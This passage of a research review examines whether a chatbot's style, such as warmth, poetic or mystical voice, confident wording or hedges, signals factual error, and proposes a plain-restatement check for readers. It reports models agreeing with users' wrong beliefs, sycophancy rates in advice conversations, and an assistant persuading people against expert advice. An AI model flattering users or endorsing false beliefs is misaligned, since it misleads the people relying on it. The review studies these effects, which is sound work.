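The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average rise in error rate was 7.43 percentage points after allowing for differences between models and tests. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages and probably describes particular models or conditions.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

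Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

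In the most informative control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning a model to change its style doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, so the control doesn't show which feature of the warm replies made the warm models less accurate.

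A rough calculation from these figures suggests that warmth is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a reader gets half their answers from an original model that is wrong 15% of the time, and half from a warm version that is wrong 22.4% of the time. The warm model supplies 47.7% of the right answers and 59.9% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 for a warm answer being right. A warm answer is therefore 77.6% likely to be right, compared with 81.3% for all answers. Warmth stops being evidence for someone who uses only the warm model, because that model's right and wrong answers are both warm. The study did not test whether a single model's warmest answers are the most likely to be wrong.

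### Answers in a requested voice

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that measured how many errors a model makes when asked to answer factual questions in verse or a religious voice. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*. They steered the activations of an older model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, instead of asking it for a style. The model answered questions from TruthfulQA in the style of Shakespeare, and Chinese translations of them in the style of the classical novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

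The researchers compared five existing steering methods with their own, StyliTruth, which is meant to change the style without disturbing the model's representation of truth. The table shows how many answers a classifier matched to the intended style, and how many an automated judge rated both truthful and informative.

| Method | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: truthful and informative | Chinese novel: in style | Chinese novel: truthful and informative |
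|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 39% | 24% | 8% | 60% |
| Vector Prompt | 99% | 8% | 99% | 22% |
| CAA | 81% | 14% | 96% | 29% |
| ITI | 99% | 19% | 98% | 10% |
| DRESS | 98% | 33% | 99% | 31% |
| StyliTruth | 98% | 39% | 91% | 50% |

In Chinese, the method that barely changed the style gave the most truthful answers, which fits Shen and colleagues' view that there is a trade-off between style and truthfulness. But in English, the method with the weakest style was less truthful than two methods with much stronger styles. The results include no figures for the unedited model, so they can't show how much adding the style reduced accuracy. The truthfulness scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that each test had only 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth beat DRESS in English by four answers.

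Shen and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. In heads sensitive to both style and truth, the style and truth directions overlapped more than in other heads, so steering towards Shakespeare could also push the model away from the truth. They report a p-value of 0.0011 for this difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.007 at best. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from steering itself rather than from the style, since strong steering reduced output quality in the work on the Assistant Axis.

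Other experiments gave models a professional persona through an ordinary prompt. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona such as a cardiologist. With the persona, an automated judge's scores for correct claims about the subject rose by 0.5 to 9.1 percentage points in seven models and fell by 4.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for avoiding unsupported details, such as invented references, rose or fell by less than 2.5 points. Scores for following explicit instructions, such as a word limit, fell by 17 to 30 points in every model.

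The judge did not look anything up, so its scores for correctness could partly reflect how expert an answer sounded. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every expert persona lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The shortest persona lowered it least. The paper suggests that a persona directs the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Ji and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, since their models followed instructions worse when they had a persona.

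*Principled Personas* (2025) found that adding an irrelevant name or colour to a persona often lowered performance, including in the largest models. So if a model made more mistakes when told to answer as a prophet, the prophetic style might not be the cause. To find out, researchers would have to compare the prophet with an equally long persona that wrote plainly.

### Confident wording

A model's confident wording would be useful evidence of correctness if the model used it more often when it was right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested this with expressions of certainty and doubt in short answers to questions in English, and concluded that these expressions are an unreliable guide to a model's performance.

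A model's wording could fail as evidence of correctness because the words don't match the model's internal confidence, or because that confidence doesn't match the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examined the first possibility. For each expression of uncertainty, it averaged the model's internal confidence over all the times the model used that expression in a given task. This method allows for the possibility that a model uses "probably" to mean something different from what people mean by it. Even so, the models did not use their expressions consistently.

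It is hard for a reader to learn from experience how well a chatbot's style indicates correctness if the relationship varies by topic. Suppose a chatbot writes "certainly" in 60% of its correct answers about geography and 30% of its wrong ones. The word is twice as likely to appear in a correct answer as in a wrong one, so seeing it should raise a reader's estimate that an answer is correct from 80% to 89%. If the chatbot writes "certainly" in 60% of both its correct and its wrong answers about medicine, the word doesn't help the reader judge whether those answers are correct. A reader who had learned to trust the word on geography would be overconfident about medicine.

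Length is no better established as a sign of error. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) starts from the idea that models, like people, become wordy when they are unsure. But in the warmth study, the error rate was about 0.3 percentage points lower for every additional 100 characters. Both could be right, because a long answer may contain padding or useful detail.

### Three reasons style and error might go together

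If ornate answers are wrong more often, the style itself may make them less accurate, for instance when a model uses a word that suits the rhythm instead of a more exact one. Alternatively, the same training or persona drift may cause both the style and the errors, or both may be more common on certain topics.

The topic alone can produce a strong association between style and correctness. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about code and 1,000 about the meaning of dreams. It gets 90% of the code questions and 60% of the dream questions right. It writes ornately in 2% of its answers about code and 40% of those about dreams, whether they are right or wrong. Across both topics, 17.2% of the correct answers and 32.4% of the wrong ones are ornate. The likelihood ratio is 0.53, almost as low as in the first example, but within each topic it is 1. Readers know which topic they asked about,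 so they should lower their trust if the question is about dreams and then ignore the style.

Real conversations show some sign of such a pattern. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated judge found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Mystical wording is probably also more common in conversations about spirituality, so it could accompany sycophancy without causing it. But Anthropic did not measure style, and sycophancy is not the same as factual error.

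To separate the three explanations, researchers could have an original model and a version whose training had made it ornate answer the same factual questions twice, once plainly and once ornately. The table shows the expected results compared with the original model writing plainly.

| Cause of the errors | Original model told to write ornately | Ornate model told to write plainly |
|---|---|---|
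| The style itself | More errors | No extra errors |
| Shared training | No extra errors | More errors |
| Topic | No extra errors | No extra errors |

Drift is harder to test this way, because a request for plain writing could bring a model back to its assistant persona. Researchers could instead use activation capping to keep the model close to that persona while it writes ornate prose. If the errors then disappeared but the style remained, drift would be the more likely cause of the errors.

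The warmth experiment covers part of this design. The original and warm models answered the same questions, so the topic can't explain the difference between them. The researchers also tried putting their instructions for warmth in a system prompt instead of training the model. Errors rose in some cases, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than after training. The prompt asked the model to validate the user's feelings as well as to use warm words, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

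The best-supported explanation for why warm models make more errors is that the same training produces both the warmth and the errors. Warm wording can evidently carry accurate content, since GPT-4o rewrote the training replies with instructions to keep the facts, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 against the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that a model that learns warmth from their writing may learn this habit too. The effect was larger when users stated a wrong belief, which fits this account because that is when a kind person would be most tempted to agree. But nobody tested whether the warm models still made these errors when told to answer coldly.

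Training can also change more than a model's wording. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true, and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of false beliefs from the figure's era by only 0.05, and the model kept asserting such beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method of character training raised the score by 0.124, and the model then kept asserting them 62.3% of the time.

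The researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, if a model lightly trained to speak as Darwin makes an outdated claim, a user can probably get the modern answer by asking it to step out of the role. After deeper training, the model may repeat the outdated claim even outside the role.

For poetic and mystical styles, the evidence doesn't favour any of the three explanations. The Shakespeare experiment weakly supports the idea that the style itself makes answers less accurate, and the spirituality figures make the topic a plausible cause in real conversations. No study here measured how often mystical wording occurs in a model's correct and wrong answers, so readers have no likelihood ratio for judging an answer by that wording.

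### Safe answers and accurate answers

Some studies report that spiritual or contemplative language makes models safer, which can seem like a reason to believe what they write in that style. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), prompts based on ideas such as mindfulness and boundless care raised a model's safety scores on 100 harmful requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who had found more safe answers after blissful dialogues, also tested a 171-word contemplative prompt. It sharply increased the share of safe answers to harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

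As with the blissful dialogues, these tests measured safety, not accuracy. A vague remark about the sanctity of life is a safe response, though it may make no factual claim. Accuracy can even lower a model's score on tests of harmful requests, because correct instructions for making a poison are unsafe. A model that had lost some of its knowledge of chemistry could give less useful instructions and so get a better safety score.

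A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to wisdom. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried the prompt "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes", the models' answers to harmful requests became much safer, largely because the models refused more often, even when requests were harmless. The contemplative prompt avoided most of this problem, but it also made models more likely to agree that truth is relative. It is unknown whether that affects their answers to factual questions.

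The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did but made more factual errors, so a model can become less accurate without becoming less safe. A contemplative prompt could have the same effect, or it could leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. Researchers could test this by giving a model MedQA and TriviaQA questions with and without the prompt.

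## How users can match their trust to accuracy across styles

Nobody has established a link between mystical wording and errors, so readers need another way to judge a model's claims. They judge claims poorly even when the model answers in ordinary explanatory prose.

### What models know and what readers infer

Steyvers and colleagues compared the confidence readers drew from a model's explanations with the model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, internal confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

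The table shows discernment as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence contained information about correctness that readers did not get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better than others at judging the answers.

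Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which left the models right only 50–63% of the time, and readers used to more reliable chatbots could reasonably have expected better. Overestimation doesn't explain the low scores in the table, because those depend on how readers ranked the answers, not on their average confidence.

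A second set of experiments, with 179 people, varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers had more confidence in long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, than in short ones, with medians of 24 to 34. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Length seems to have changed response bias without improving discernment. Poetic and ritual versions of a claim are often longer than plain ones, as in the vitamin C examples, so unless an experiment on register controls for length, its results could reflect length rather than ornament.

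Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Participants had already seen each kind of wording at every level of model confidence, so instead of running a new experiment, the researchers kept only the judgements where the two matched. In this subset, readers' calibration and discernment improved for all three models. Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

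Recognising that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't know a better one. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched subset. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Expressions of doubt

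Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those beginning "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. They relied on answers beginning with even the fairly neutral "I would answer it's" 68% of the time.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One group saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal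 for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

Agreeing with the search engine counts as a hit when it was right and a false alarm when it was wrong, so the results give approximate values of d′ (discernment) and c (response bias). The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
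|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 1.15 | −0.20 |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which questions got a hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. People reported searching the internet more often after a first-person hedge, and several wrote that they had checked because the system sounded unsure.

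Hedges look less helpful when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within a group. With an impersonal hedge, people were right less often when the system was right (83.1%, compared with 94.8% without the hedge) and more often when it was wrong (48.0%, compared with 32.8%). By the same calculation, d′ was 0.91 with the hedge and 1.18 without it, so the hedge made people more suspicious of an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. In the group that saw first-person hedges, d′ was about 1.3 with or without the hedge. That group's overall gain came partly from unhedged answers, where people caught more errors than the group that saw no hedges. Doubt about some answers may have made them more careful with the rest. Kim and colleagues describe the separate analysis of right and wrong answers as exploratory, and it used four questions of each kind.

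The group without AI did best overall, but this result depends on the system being right only half the time. If people kept responding as they did here, those who saw unhedged answers would overtake the group without AI once the system was right about 75% of the time, and those who saw first-person hedges would overtake it at about 58%. First-person hedges also made people want to use the system less.

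Readers of different languages respond differently to hedges. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese participants were more likely to rely on hedged answers. Their risk of over-reliance was 1.5 times that of English participants. If developers tune hedging to its effect on English speakers, other users' trust could therefore be a poor match for the model's accuracy.

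### A plain-restatement check

Hedges depend on the developer, but a reader can take an ornate answer apart without any help. The method has four steps:

1. List every part of the passage that could be true or false, including anything it implies.
2. Rewrite each part in literal words, keeping the same scope, such as "most people" or "always".
3. Set aside the parts that make no claim. If no observation could count against a sentence, it belongs here.
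4. Look up the remaining claims in a source that doesn't come from the model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Moon and gets this invented reply:

Users can set aside a passage's style by restating each claim in plain words and checking it separately. For example, a model might write, "Behold the Moon, O Wanderer, who has shown the Earth one face through all the ages of your kind. Upon her other face no dawn has ever broken. The Hidden is the silence in which Light remembers its own name." All three sentences sound equally certain, but they don't deserve equal trust. The first means that the same side of the Moon has faced Earth for as long as humans have existed, which is true. The second means that the sun never rises on the far side, which is false, since the sun rises there about once a month. The third has no clear factual claim to check, so a user has no reason to count it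 as evidence that the passage is accurate.

| Part of the reply | Literal version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "shown the Earth one face" | The same side of the Moon has faced the Earth for as long as people have existed. | True |
| "no dawn has ever broken" | The Sun never rises on the far side of the Moon. | False |
| "Light remembers its own name" | None | No claim |

A user can check the first two sentences in an astronomy textbook. The Moon turns once on its axis for every orbit, which keeps one side facing the Earth, but the far side gets about two weeks of daylight each month, like the near side. Both sentences sound equally authoritative in the original, and the false one seems to follow from the true one. The third sentence can stay in the poem, but it gives no reason to believe anything else in the reply.

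Readers should write down the literal version of a passage before looking anything up. Otherwise, someone who learns that the far side of the Moon has sunrises may decide that "no dawn" meant only "no dawn visible from here". That reading is true, but it changes the original claim to make it correct. If two literal versions seem equally fair at the start, readers should check both.

No experiment described here has tested the whole method. The second and third steps have indirect support from the experiment in which telling people to separate a saying's meaning from its poetic qualities weakened the advantage of rhyme. Listing every claim and writing the literal version first are reasonable advice, but none of these experiments support them.

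The evidence for looking things up is mixed. In the medical experiment, people without AI, who mostly searched the internet, were correct about twice as often as those who saw unhedged AI answers that were wrong. Part of that difference must come from never having seen the wrong answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them, and recorded the web pages they opened. People who visited more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. This is a correlation, and those who searched most may have found the questions hardest. The paper also cites five earlier experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news articles. A search helps only if it leads to a reliable source, so it makes sense to choose a source for its quality instead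 of taking the first page that agrees.

### Why the same model can't verify itself

A chatbot can help with the first two steps, because they involve rewriting. If the user asks it to put the reply about the Moon in plain words, it may state clearly that the Sun never rises on the far side. This false claim is then easier to look up, but the restatement isn't evidence that it's true. If the model gives a different answer instead, the user has two conflicting claims and still needs a way to choose between them.

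A hypothetical example shows why getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when asked again, repeats 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Among the repeated answers, 0.76/(0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%, are right, barely above the original 80%. Suppose the reader instead checks the answers in a reference work that confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Among the confirmed answers, 0.76/(0.76 + 0.01), or about 99%, are right. The reference work is a better check because it rarely contains the same mistakes as the model's answers.

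Readers may find a repeated answer reassuring. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research showing that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. A sycophantic model may also confirm a claim because its user seems to want it confirmed, or drop a correct claim when the user sounds doubtful.

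Checking a model's answer with another company's model is better than checking it with the same model, but different models can share errors. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate when the original chatbot was right, but not detectably more accurate when it was wrong. This could be because the other AI tools tended to confirm correct answers but often failed to expose mistakes, although the study did not record their answers.

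### Discernment or suspicion

The following table compares five common proposals by whether they could improve readers' discernment or would only make them more suspicious of everything.

| Intervention | Could it improve discernment? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same label or warning on every answer | Only if it prompts people to check | Indirect |
| Hedges matched to measured confidence | Yes, as far as the model's confidence tracks correctness | Selected trials from an experiment |
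| Links to sources | Yes, if people open them and they support the claim | Mixed |
| User training | Possibly | Correlations that point in different directions |
| Plain default style | Not by itself, though it may remove one source of error | Mixed |

A warning that appears on every reply doesn't help users tell which replies are wrong. Its direct effect is on response bias, or how readily people accept replies in general, and this can make them less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. With a system that is right half the time, these reactions would raise accuracy slightly overall, but with one that is right 90% of the time, they would lower it by 9 points. Warnings about a specific influence may work better, but even simulated users who knew about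 sycophancy sometimes spiralled into false beliefs.

Hedges that follow the model's confidence avoid this problem because they lead readers to doubt the answers most likely to be wrong. But they can't reveal errors the model makes with high confidence. They may also be hard to use in a mystical style, where "perhaps" can sound like part of the tone rather than a sign of uncertainty.

Sources give readers something to check, but chatbots often mention evidence without linking to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers containing something checkable. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% included a web address. The records may have lost some links, so the true gap could be smaller. Biswas and Lin point out that a phrase such as "according to the official notice" suggests that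 evidence exists without letting anyone inspect it. A mystical reply that appeals to "the ancients" has the same problem, and its source is even harder to trace.

A linked source may not support the claim beside it, and people don't always open it. In the medical experiment, participants clicked a link on only about a third of the questions but said they had used the linked sources about twice as often. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak.

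Findings by Yazan and colleagues suggest that training should help users tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than only lower their trust. People who generally trusted chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, consistent with a difference in response bias. Training that only lowered trust would probably reverse this pattern, with no clear net benefit. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and about as accurate as others when it was right, which looks more like discernment. But participants rated their own knowledge after the task, and nobody received training.

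The same study offers some support for a plain default style. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis. They also tended to agree more with its right answers, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made them readier to accept answers in general.

In a second experiment by the same team, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. They saw experts' advice to budget money for the project's risks, then discussed it with an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not explain its points through the participant's job and hobbies. The neutral assistant that did not use these personal details was the most persuasive. In every version,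 most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds.

The experiment's task had no correct answer, so it could not measure whether participants trusted accurate answers more than inaccurate ones, and its warm version consisted of greetings, praise and emojis. Still, it shows that plain language can be highly persuasive. Participants who rated their AI literacy highly also relied on the assistant more, so general familiarity with AI may not protect people.

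### What developers have changed

Developers have mostly tried to reduce sycophancy and give users control over tone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). GPT-4o appeared most often in the records of delusional conversations, but OpenAI did not mention delusions or sycophancy in the announcement. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Other companies could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

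OpenAI had already withdrawn the model once, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its warmth and conversational style. In the week before the January announcement, OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model release notes*. The company's changes therefore don't amount to a move towards plainer language.

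Google addressed belief more directly in April 2026. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write that the company trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, but to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". This could help in some mystical conversations. For example, Gemini could accept that a user had felt a powerful presence without agreeing that a spirit had contacted them. But the statement concerns people in acute mental health situations and includes no test results, so it is unclear how Gemini treats a healthy user who asks for a prophecy.

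Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports AI companies' own measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI said that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and that Opus 4.8 improved on this. Less sycophancy should remove one cause of false belief, but the companies measured the models' replies, so these figures don't show that users got better at matching their trust to accuracy. Myra Cheng, who studies sycophancy at Stanford, told the newspaper that sycophancy is hard to eliminate because a model can't know which parts of a user's account are wrong.

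Developers could also use activation capping to keep a model near its assistant persona, which might prevent unrequested mystical language. They should not use it for people who want such language.

### The cost of a plain style

People have good reasons to ask a chatbot for something other than plain prose, such as a poem for a funeral, a prayer in the language of their own tradition, or a kind reply at a bad time. The users who asked for GPT-4o's return also mentioned creative work. A developer who made every answer plain to keep style from affecting belief would take these uses away, and no experiment has yet measured that effect for mystical wording.

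Some requests for guidance also have no correct answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who treat chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions, and notes that appropriate use is hard to separate from over-reliance when there is no outcome to check. A user who asks whether to forgive a parent can't calibrate their trust by comparing the reply with a correct answer, whatever the reply's style. They can still apply the restatement check to factual claims in the advice, such as a statement about how estranged families usually fare.

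A uniformly flat style could hide errors just as well as an ornate one. Some readers are already wary of a false claim about vitamins when it is written as a prophecy, but would accept it in a tidy paragraph with a heading. The participants who barely beat chance in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiments were reading ordinary explanations of physics, history and other subjects. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and that structured answers and citations can make them seem more expert.

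A chatbot could instead write the psalm or poem the user wanted and list its factual claims underneath in literal words, with a link for each. This would do the first three steps of the restatement check for the reader. But the same model would write the list, so the list could repeat the poem's errors or leave out a claim, and the reader would still have to open the links.
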